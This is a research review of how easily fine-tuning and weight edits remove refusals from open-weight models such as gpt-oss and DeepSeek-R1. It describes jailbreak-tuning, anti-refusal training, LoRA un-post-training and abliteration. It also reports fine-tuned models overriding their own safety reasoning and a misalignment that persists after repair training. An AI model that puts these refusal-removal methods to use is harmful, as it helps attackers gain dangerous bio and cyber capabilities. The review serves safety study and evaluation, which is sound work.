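Only the Gryphon test drew many refusals. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on it because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. The other three tests ask harmless questions about skills that someone making a weapon would also need. The released model answers these without fine-tuning, so its scores on them don't measure how often it refuses dangerous requests.

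Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the anti-refusal training and the web browser. Much of the knowledge was therefore already in the downloadable weights or available through a web search. On the two tests of debugging lab procedures, where they had most wanted an improvement, the model stayed below the experts even after targeted training. It also didn't help to ask several copies of the model the same multiple-choice question and take the most common answer.

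OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with a non-refusing version of o3, its own closed reasoning model, and with three open models: R1-0528 (an update of DeepSeek-R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA and within the margin of error of all three open models on Gryphon. It was clearly ahead of them only on TroubleshootingBench, where the unmodified gpt-oss was also clearly ahead. That test has just 52 questions, so each one is worth almost two percentage points.

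SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests, covering human pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare expertise. On average across these tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored roughly the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's model card rates it lower, "below our OpenAI o3 models in overall reliability and depth". The difference may be because SecureBio's wider assessment included long design tasks and manual probing as well as question sets. That assessment finished before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, but both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in OpenAI's own follow-up tests.

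### Did filtering the training data hold the model back?

OpenAI removed hazardous text before pre-training, which might have lowered the biology scores. It also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of this cut, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability that was trained without it. If the cut mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

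Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins" for safety. They also suggest that an attacker might gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second conclusion is weaker because they did not test such training, and elsewhere in the paper they say that adding the filtered documents back might make the model more capable.

The comparison also tests only mild filtering, since it sets a model trained on half the biology data against one trained on all of it, and the two models may differ in other ways. More thorough filtering can have a much larger effect. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on the safety of open models, the Deep Ignorance project trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text on biological risks, and they scored close to chance when tested on the subject. The o4-mini result is therefore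 better evidence about OpenAI's light cut to its biology data than about filtering in general, but it does make it less likely that the halving explains gpt-oss's scores.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. The model had a terminal and a web browser, with sites that contained solutions blocked. The challenges came from high-school competitions, college competitions and an uncategorised set. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

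The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3's. The gap was 3 percentage points, according to OpenAI's model card. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, and had the model propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods added more than 4 points.

A harder test used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where the model has to link several steps into one operation. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium, and expected a professional to be able to solve all five. Without hints, every model scored 0% on every range. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but the model card reports none.

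An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of professional challenges solved within *k* attempts as

*1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*,

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* reflects how far repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If *α* were 1, every attempt would be independent. If it were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. Fitting this to their results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They point out that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone working offline, but would probably deter an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a live system.

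### Why so much extra training added so little

Removing refusals and training with a browser had both helped in biology, but neither helped on the cybersecurity tests. gpt-oss had never refused those tests, so removing its refusals made no difference. Although OpenAI had trained it with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the failures came from weaknesses in working through a long task and had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, guessed at answers and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL on long tasks, so training on another 264 puzzles was unlikely to add much. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they did not expect dramatic changes in general ability after so much earlier RL.

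The way RL works supports the same conclusion. Under GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, a model that fails a problem on every attempt learns nothing from that problem, because all its answers get the same score. OpenAI does not disclose its algorithm, but any method that rewards success needs the model to succeed occasionally.

Heavy RL may therefore leave a model with little room to improve through more RL. This limit is not the same as robustness to fine-tuning, because the extra RL hardly changed gpt-oss's cyber skills, but the same kind of training reduced its refusals to nearly zero. The developer's RL may even save an attacker work, since the downloaded model already has the skills and only the refusals are left to remove.

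### From test scores to a decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the tests, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues argue that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scores below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. They also argue that other open models were nearly as capable, so releasing gpt-oss would add little danger.

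The second argument relies on an uneven comparison. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and gave it a browser, but did neither for the rival open models, whose refusals it bypassed with jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling. The rivals' scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from those models. OpenAI did test Perplexity's Deep Research, apparently R1 with browsing added, as a rough guide to what a browser could contribute.

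This unevenness helps OpenAI's case, because if the rivals would have scored higher after fine-tuning, gpt-oss adds even less to what was already available. But the comparison can't be used to rank the models by how dangerous they become under attack or how long their refusals last. That would require giving each one the same fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach High or worse without any single one standing out. A developer that compares its model only with competitors' models could therefore approve every release in the series.

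The first argument depends on where the High threshold lies, which OpenAI has not published. o3 seems to have been close to it. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The conclusion that o3 was below the threshold therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA. A reviewer advised dropping that test, but OpenAI kept it because, it said, the test provided a unique safety signal. o3 also scored below the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench, which gives the conclusion some further support. But scoring below o3 is not very reassuring if o3 was only just below the threshold, especially as OpenAI serves o3 behind its own safeguards and cannot do that for gpt-oss.

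OpenAI may also have stopped short of the worst case. It assumed an attacker with a large budget but did not try everything such an attacker could afford. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, that they used basic tools, and that some margins of error were several points wide.

In the August 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI wrote that the results contributed to its decision to release the model. In the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, OpenAI wrote instead that the results led it to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The later wording is closer to what the experiments can support, because most of the evidence compares gpt-oss with other models.

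### What METR's review covered

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. METR, which published its account in October 2025, had seen an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers therefore commented on the plan and the o4-mini trial run before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

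OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the attempt to draw out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers richer than the one it had assumed, or about cases such as a biology start-up heavily retraining gpt-oss for its own purposes and publishing the result for others to build on.

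METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the figures in METR's own table add up to eight. According to OpenAI's model card, all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR's count by type is as follows.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
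| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI made some substantive changes. It added training material closer to ProtocolQA, reran the models on a corrected version of that test, and stated its assumptions about the attacker. It declined to extend a more elaborate way of running the model to every test, because partial trials suggested little further gain. It also declined to compare open and closed models with refusals scored as zero, because closed models rarely refused most of the biology questions.

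In one urgent recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to publish refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version of gpt-oss that had received only the anti-refusal training, and METR counted the request as met. These results help show how removing refusals affects each score, but they don't show how much training this took. OpenAI's summary of its responses lists cost estimates for later follow-up.

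METR and OpenAI disagreed most about the High threshold. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR classed this item as partly addressed and its other five urgent items as implemented. Outsiders can check the scores, but they can't check the conclusion OpenAI drew from them until it publishes the thresholds.

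METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says this did not alter its conclusions. It made one material edit, removing a reference to how the early draft and the published paper differed on these thresholds, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. These terms make the review less than an independent audit, though most open models get less outside review than this.

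### What has changed since 2025

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the models and experts of mid-2025, and several of those comparisons are now out of date. o3 was already no longer OpenAI's most worrying model in biology, since the company was treating ChatGPT agent as High capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting lab work, a kind of task on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 had both fallen short of experts. Citing external data, the report also puts open models only four to eight months behind closed ones.

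Open models have improved in cybersecurity too. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. TechInformed reports that K3 completed a simulated network attack. The simulation was not one of OpenAI's five ranges, so the result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 2025 results, but an open model can now complete a kind of task that every model in OpenAI's experiment failed.

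Closed models are still ahead. On 41 tasks built on flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

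The claim that gpt-oss added little to the danger from open models therefore applies only to August 2025. Successors to gpt-oss need their own tests against current models. The finding about refusals is less dated because it does not depend on how gpt-oss compares with other models.

### A smaller intervention by an outsider

Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, modified the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on a far smaller budget. According to VentureBeat (2025), he wanted to undo the post-training and recover something like the base model, which OpenAI has never released. He first tried to do this with prompts, but that did not work. He then reasoned that if the weights still held most of what the model learned in pre-training, a small change might bring the old behaviour back.

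Morris trained a LoRA add-on of about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of gpt-oss-20b's 21 billion, on about 20,000 documents of ordinary web text. The run took four days on eight GPUs, which would cost roughly $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. The resulting model, gpt-oss-20b-base, no longer reasons step by step by default. It produces text that the original would refuse to write, including instructions for illegal acts, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tested.

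Some people objected that this only imitates a base model. Training any model on web pages will teach it to write like a web page, whether or not it kept its original behaviour. Morris agreed that he had not recovered the original weights, but claims that he "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning that the new model gives each possible next word roughly the same probability as the base model did. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error, because they don't have the original base model to compare it with. The small size of the add-on fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since 60 million parameters are enough to learn a new style.

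The model stopped refusing in its new mode, even though the add-on was small and the training text was not chosen to be harmful. For fine-tuning robustness, this matters more than whether the old behaviour came back or a new one replaced it.

But Morris did not show that gpt-oss-20b's refusals can be removed while its abilities stay intact. His model sometimes still behaves like a polite assistant when the prompt is laid out as a conversation, and it can still reason in OpenAI's original chat format, though less well. VentureBeat's account is based on short tests and gives no refusal rate for either format, so the model may still refuse requests made in the usual way. Morris reported the cost of bypassing the assistant behavior that OpenAI had trained, while OpenAI trained the assistant to comply and did not publish the cost.

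## What happened when DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions were fine-tuned?

Outside researchers began fine-tuning DeepSeek's reasoning models within about two weeks of R1's release in January 2025. They published how many harmful examples they used, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss, so their results are better evidence of how the number of examples affects the outcome. But nearly all of them used the distilled models, which learned to reason by imitation and had no RL from DeepSeek, so the results don't settle how heavy RL affects robustness to fine-tuning. At least two companies have fine-tuned the full R1, mainly to remove its political censorship, which is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests.

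### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025), a study by the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested a fine-tuning attack on R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three closed models that customers could pay to fine-tune: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before the attack, all four refused almost every harmful request, and the highest StrongREJECT score was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards every model scored above 80% and rarely refused, so most replies must have been specific and convincing.

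The researchers used a method that FAR.AI calls jailbreak-tuning, in which they added a jailbreak phrase to the fine-tuning examples and again to the prompts when they tested the model. They suspect that this works better than ordinary harmful fine-tuning because it focuses all the training on one weakness.

| Model | Harmful examples | Harmless examples mixed in | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
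| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |

The distilled model received 15 times as many harmful examples as GPT-4o, and Gemini received 50 times as many. These amounts partly reflect the companies' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic screened the data that customers uploaded, so harmful examples could make up only a small share, while Google did not block them before training. The amounts therefore don't establish that GPT-4o was the easiest to break or Gemini the hardest.

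The headline results also cover only one number of harmful examples per model, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit on how many that model needed. Under these conditions, GPT-4o needed at most 100, the distilled model at most 1,500 and Gemini at most 5,000, but the true minimums could come in any order. They may also be far lower, since *Jailbreak-Tuning*, FAR.AI's follow-up paper (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), reports that as few as 10 harmful examples can remove refusals almost entirely.

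The mixture of training data matters as well as the number of examples. In the follow-up paper, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 50 points higher after training on purely harmful data than after training on a mixture with 2% harmful data. The February experiment varied the mixture, the kind of harmless text and the jailbreak phrase from model to model. All four models also ended up above 80%, so the attack was too strong to reveal differences in their robustness, as was the attack Yang and colleagues used on eight chat models in 2023.

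The experiment shows that a written chain of thought gave R1-Distill-Llama-70B no lasting protection against fine-tuning on 1,500 harmful examples. FAR.AI tried more than 30 versions of the attack, and in seven of them the model answered even the test request it refused most often. The researchers set aside one version with an even higher score because the model had stopped reasoning and its answers had got worse.

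Murphy and colleagues tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 only with jailbreak prompts, and it seemed somewhat less resistant to them than the other models. They planned to fine-tune it for their next paper, but *Jailbreak-Tuning* reports no results for any DeepSeek model.

### A smaller model and 240 harmful examples

In *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) of the University of Bristol used LoRA to fine-tune R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 240 harmful examples for 40 steps. For comparison, they gave the same training to Mistral-7B, which answers without a chain of thought. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests in six categories, including cybercrime and harassment, after checking that no request overlapped with the training data.

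The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% for the distilled model and from 8% to 78% for Mistral-7B. The 18-point gap between the final rates is too large to be due to chance alone, although with 100 requests, chance could easily move either rate by several points.

The reasoning model looks more fragile on these figures, but the two models may have lost their refusals at much the same rate, with the distilled model better able to answer the questions. When Xu and colleagues read the replies, they found that Mistral-7B scored lower mainly because it misunderstood questions that required specialist knowledge and gave irrelevant answers, which count as failed attacks just as refusals do. They also discarded replies in which the reasoning model had misunderstood the question but do not appear to have done the same for Mistral-7B, which would widen the gap.

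The 240 examples used to fine-tune R1-Distill-Llama-8B are not far above the 50 to 100 that removed most refusals from earlier chat models, and 240 is again only an upper bound, so the model may have needed fewer. It clearly did not need the thousands that the hypothesis would predict for a model whose reasoning protected its refusals.

The Bristol team also read the chains of thought. Before fine-tuning, the model usually recognised early that a request was harmful, considered why someone might ask, and looked for a safe alternative. Sometimes it started working on the request, then stopped. It failed only twice, both times on requests about preparing chemicals, when it gave the steps along with safety warnings.

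After fine-tuning, the model rarely mentioned safety. When it did, it overrode the concern later in its reasoning. In some cases it assigned itself a professional role, such as biomedical researcher or cybersecurity expert, and then wrote a more detailed and credible answer. It also broke down requests that the fine-tuned Mistral-7B still refused and identified the information needed to answer them.

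The training examples paired each request with a harmful answer and apparently contained no reasoning. If so, training on the answers alone was enough to change the reasoning the model produced before answering. This is a problem for the idea that a chain of thought can act as a second line of defence, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and fine-tuning changed both. Deliberative alignment might hold up better because it trains the safety reasoning directly, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B never had that training.

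Even the unmodified model sometimes wrote harmful details in its chain of thought before refusing in its answer. A later University of Bristol paper, *Reasoning That Leaks, Fine-Tuning That Amplifies* (2026), studied six models with chains of thought and three without. It reports that the reasoning frequently contained more harmful and usable material than the final answer, even when that answer was a refusal. An attack success rate based only on final answers can therefore make a reasoning model look safer than it is, both before and after fine-tuning.

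### What distilled models can and cannot show

These attacks are easier to interpret if we know where each model's refusals came from. R1-Distill-Llama-8B started as a base model with no safety training, yet it gave harmful answers to only 2% of the Bristol team's requests. It probably learned most of that caution from DeepSeek's 800,000 SFT examples, which suggests that imitation can pass on refusals even when the dataset is mostly mathematics and code.

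The result for R1-Distill-Llama-70B is harder to interpret because the model started from one that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. FAR.AI's fine-tuning may have mainly undone that training.

Both attacks are good evidence that a long chain of thought does not by itself make refusals hard to remove. The distilled models write the same kind of reasoning as R1, and Xu and colleagues saw one model's reasoning end in refusal before the attack and in compliance after it.

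The attacks can't show whether RL makes refusals harder to remove, easier to remove, or neither. Xu and colleagues state that their model had SFT without the RL phase, which is easy to miss when a paper has "DeepSeek" in its title.

Both studies also lack a test of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model from which the distilled model was trained. Fine-tuning it on the same 1,500 harmful examples, and on several smaller sets, would show whether distillation had made refusals easier or harder to remove. GPT-4o and Mistral-7B differ from the distilled models in too many ways to serve as the baseline.

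People prefer to fine-tune the distilled models mostly because they need less memory. At 16 bits per parameter, R1's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, while those of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a single graphics card. Even with LoRA, the frozen weights have to be held in memory. Companies with large computing budgets can fine-tune R1 itself, and two of them have published their results.

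### Removing political censorship from the full R1

R1 avoids many subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned the full model to answer questions about them and released the result as R1-1776.

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, experts identified around 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity found 40,000 prompts that touched on them. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, gives the same figures. Perplexity removed prompts with personal information, prepared factual answers with chains of thought in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on them. The 40,000 prompts equal about 5% of the number of examples DeepSeek used in R1's second round of SFT.

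On 1,000 test prompts, the original R1 censored about 85% of its answers, and the fine-tuned R1-1776 censored none. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, censored about 73%. R1 had much more post-training than V3 and was more heavily censored, but fine-tuning still removed the censorship completely on this test.

R1-1776 also kept its reasoning ability. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, against 80.96% for R1, and the two models differed by a few tenths of a point on three other tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The AIME drop is 1.4% of R1's score, well inside the 10% margin that *TamperBench* allows. Perplexity describes the two models as "on par" in its model card, *R1 1776*. However, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's model card for a rival fine-tune, reports that R1-1776 got significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese.

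This is the most direct evidence so far against the stronger version of the hypothesis, that heavy post-training of any kind makes a model's existing behaviour hard to change. The full R1 had the RL that the distilled models lacked, and ordinary SFT still removed a behaviour DeepSeek had trained into it. If RL had tied that behaviour tightly to R1's reasoning, removing it should have lowered R1's mathematics scores more. But Perplexity used 40,000 examples, hundreds of times as many as it took to make earlier chat models comply with harmful requests. It published no results for smaller amounts, so the behaviour may have persisted through the early part of training.

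Perplexity's results also don't establish that the fine-tuning removed refusals of harmful requests. Perplexity trained and tested the model on political questions, and its model card reports no test of harmful requests. A model could learn to discuss Tiananmen Square openly and still refuse to help make a poison.

With one round of fine-tuning, Microsoft made the full R1 more open about politics and more careful about harm. Microsoft trained the resulting model, MAI-DS-R1, on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics on which R1 showed bias, and 110,000 examples that taught safety and when not to comply. The model answered 99.3% of 3,300 previously blocked prompts, about as many as R1-1776. (The model card's summary says it "blocked" them, evidently a slip.) On 320 HarmBench requests, it produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1-1776.

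Microsoft does not say in its summary whether R1-1776 was more or less harmful than R1. That comparison would show whether training on 40,000 political answers had accidentally weakened R1's other refusals, as benign fine-tuning did with earlier models. The closest evidence concerns the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, which Perplexity made from the distilled model. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, prompted this and three other models to list sensitive topics, then checked which ones each model refused to discuss. The models behaved similarly on illegal activities but very differently on politics. Removing the censorship therefore seems to have left most of the other refusals intact, at least in the smaller version.

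The two kinds of refusal may also work differently inside the model. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 often left its chain of thought empty and went straight to a stock apology. In a sample of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals followed this pattern. The smaller model in the Bristol study, by contrast, gave fairly long reasoning for its refusals. Refusals without reasoning might be easier to train away without affecting the model's ability to reason. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because the 300 responses were not limited to political topics and the two studies used different models and prompts.

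Perplexity's removal of refusals was less thorough than its test implied. Many companies run models in a compressed, or quantised, form that stores each parameter with fewer bits. When Rager and colleagues ran the smaller R1-1776 at 8 bits, it refused ten groups of political topics that it did not refuse at the original 16 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the compressed version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8th, 2025.

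Rounding a model's weights can't give it new information about Chinese politics, so fine-tuning must have suppressed the old refusals without erasing them. In principle, refusals of harmful requests could return in the same way if someone removed them and then compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, though Rager and colleagues did not test that.

### Has anyone removed the refusals of a full DeepSeek model?

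As of December 2026, no known published study has fine-tuned the full R1, or a later full-size DeepSeek model, to comply with harmful requests and measured the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), but that study attacked it only with prompts.

The closest experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1, a full-size model released after R1. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning it with LoRA on code that contained security flaws. This training made V3.1 behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known from earlier research as emergent misalignment. The researchers then tried to repair the model with 100 to about 43,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers.

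Training on more repair data reduced the bad behaviour in ordinary tests. But when an instruction set up a coding task, the bad behaviour persisted even after training on the most repair data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had shown the same pattern. As with the compressed R1-1776, later training hid a behaviour that came back under conditions the standard test did not cover.

Fine-tuning that took little compute could therefore disturb V3.1's good behaviour. However, the experiment measured bad answers to ordinary questions, not refusals of harmful requests. A model can become hostile or deceptive in conversation and still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

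A direct test would compare the full R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but had far less post-training. Researchers would fine-tune both models on the same sets of harmful examples, starting with well under 100 examples and increasing the number. They would measure harmful answers and reasoning ability before fine-tuning and after training on each set size.

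## Do side-by-side tests show reasoning models resisting longer?

No published side-by-side test shows that reasoning models keep refusing after more fine-tuning than chat models do. This is limited evidence against the hypothesis, because few of the tests could have detected a difference. Most compare models that differ in much more than RL, and most apply so much fine-tuning that every model stops refusing.

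Two large tests come closest to a side-by-side comparison. Hossain and colleagues ran their *TamperBench* toolkit on 21 open models. A Microsoft team attacked 15 models, including two pairs in which the same model comes with and without reasoning training.

### What a fair test would hold equal

To isolate the effect of RL, researchers would need two models that differ only in how much RL they received. Both would have the same base model, size and design, and would refuse about the same share of harmful requests at the start. Researchers would then fine-tune both on the same harmful examples, in several different amounts. Real comparisons usually fail to meet several of these conditions.

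Different base models are trained on different text, so a model may score low on harmfulness after an attack because it lacks the relevant knowledge, as might be true of gpt-oss, rather than because it still refuses.

A model's design can matter as much as its training. R1 and gpt-oss are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, while most of the chat models in these tests are dense and use all of them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on everyday instruction data weakened refusals less in a mixture-of-experts model, which then complied with 11–22% of harmful requests, than in dense models that had every weight retrained, which complied with 41–84%. The experiment included only one mixture-of-experts model, but if gpt-oss resisted fine-tuning longer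 than a dense Llama model, its design would be a plausible reason.

Models also start from different refusal rates, as R1 and V3 did. If an attack takes one model from 98% to 5% and another from 60% to 5%, the first drops by more percentage points, but neither drop shows how long the model kept refusing.

Chance affects these results more than most of the papers acknowledge. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds typically ended 5 points apart in harmful compliance, and sometimes as much as 26. A ten-point gap between two models fine-tuned once each is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than the other.

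The kind of attack matters too. Abliteration removes refusals without further training, by editing the weights along an internal direction linked to refusing. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares four recent open models with their predecessors and concludes that abliteration is not getting uniformly harder. The paper quotes the developer of a newer editing method, who finds that the standard one works easily on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest. Stronger safety training could explain that, but so could three things that would not make refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning: changes in a model's architecture can blunt an edit, later layers can partly compensate for it, and the attacker may have estimated the direction badly.

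Finally, reasoning models are awkward to grade because a limit on reply length can cut them off in the middle of their chain of thought, before they have answered or refused. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, point out that a missing answer should not count as a successful refusal. Counting it as one makes a reasoning model look more robust than it is.

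### How a large dose hides a tenfold difference

Even two perfectly matched models can look equally fragile if the attack is too strong. Suppose a chat model and a reasoning model both refuse 98% of harmful requests. Every 10 harmful examples halve the chat model's refusal rate, while the reasoning model needs 100 examples for the same effect. These invented models would then refuse as follows:

| Harmful examples | Chat model refuses | Reasoning model refuses |
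|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 49% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

An attacker would need about 43 examples to bring the chat model's refusals down to 5%, and about 429 to do the same to the reasoning model. A test with 100 examples would clearly show this tenfold difference in robustness, but a researcher who used 1,000 would find both models' refusal rates near zero and conclude that the extra training had made no difference.

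Something similar happens with real models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 harmful examples, with three runs for each number of examples. Two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO, share a base model, but Meta post-trained the first and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) post-trained the second.

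| Harmful examples | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses | Tulu-3-8B-DPO refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92–96% | 99–100% |
| 5 | 0–5% | more than 20% |
| 10 | 20% or less | more than 20% |
| 25 | 20% or less | 1–5% |
| 100 | 0% | 1–6% |

Llama lost its refusals after 5 examples, while Tulu kept some through 10 and lost them by 25. Post-training can change how many examples an attacker needs, in this case by at least a factor of two, even when the base model and size are the same. At 100 examples, the two models no longer differed.

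Neither of these is a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show what RL does. It does suggest that the effects might be small, since someone who has to find 25 harmful examples instead of 5 will hardly notice the difference. Tests also need to start at very low doses, because Llama's refusals had already collapsed at the lowest dose Lee and colleagues tried.

### *TamperBench*: the same attacks on 21 models

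Hossain and colleagues tested every model against nine kinds of tampering. Six were harmful fine-tuning, including jailbreak-tuning and training on harmful examples in French. Two were benign fine-tuning, and the last altered the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing its weights. Each fine-tuning attack had 1,350 examples available and ran for up to 1,024 steps.

For each pair of model and fine-tuning type, they tried 40 combinations of settings. They discarded any run that exceeded their 10% limit on lost ability, such as one that removed most of Qwen3-8B's measured ability along with its refusals. From the remaining runs, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

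This is a good way to find the worst case, because a real attacker would also try several settings and keep the best. It also avoids the common unfairness of using a single fixed recipe that happens to suit one model better than another. But it isn't designed to measure how many examples an attack needs. With 1,350 examples and 40 attempts, every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models all had worst cases between 0.86 and 0.90. If one of them needed ten times as many examples as another, these scores would not show it.

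The averages over all the malicious attacks vary a little more because they include less effective attacks. Hossain and colleagues used them to compare base models with their post-trained versions. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after post-training, against 0.84 for its base model, and its worst case was 0.85 against 0.89. The other small Qwen3 models also scored lower after post-training, but Llama 3 scored higher. The table gives averages from a second, locally run grader, which scored most replies lower but showed differences in the same direction.

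| Model | Base version after attack | Post-trained version after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The base versions approximate a model with no safety training left to remove, so a post-trained model that still scores well below its base after an attack might have kept some of its safety training. The Qwen3 results fit this pattern and are the best sign in *TamperBench* that modern post-training helps.

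The sign is faint, though, partly because a StrongREJECT score also falls when a model complies but answers badly. On average, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests after the malicious attacks, against 9% for its base model, and its answers were slightly less specific and less convincing. Putting the average marks into the StrongREJECT formula from the first section gives

*post-trained: (1 − 0.15) × 0.889 ≈ 0.76*

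*base: (1 − 0.09) × 0.926 ≈ 0.84*,

where the second number in each product is the quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If Qwen3-4B had answered as well as its base model, it would have scored about 0.79. Extra refusals therefore account for roughly three-fifths of the gap and poorer answers for the rest. In Qwen3-8B, the refusal rates were almost the same (11% and 10%), and most of the small remaining gap came from the answers.

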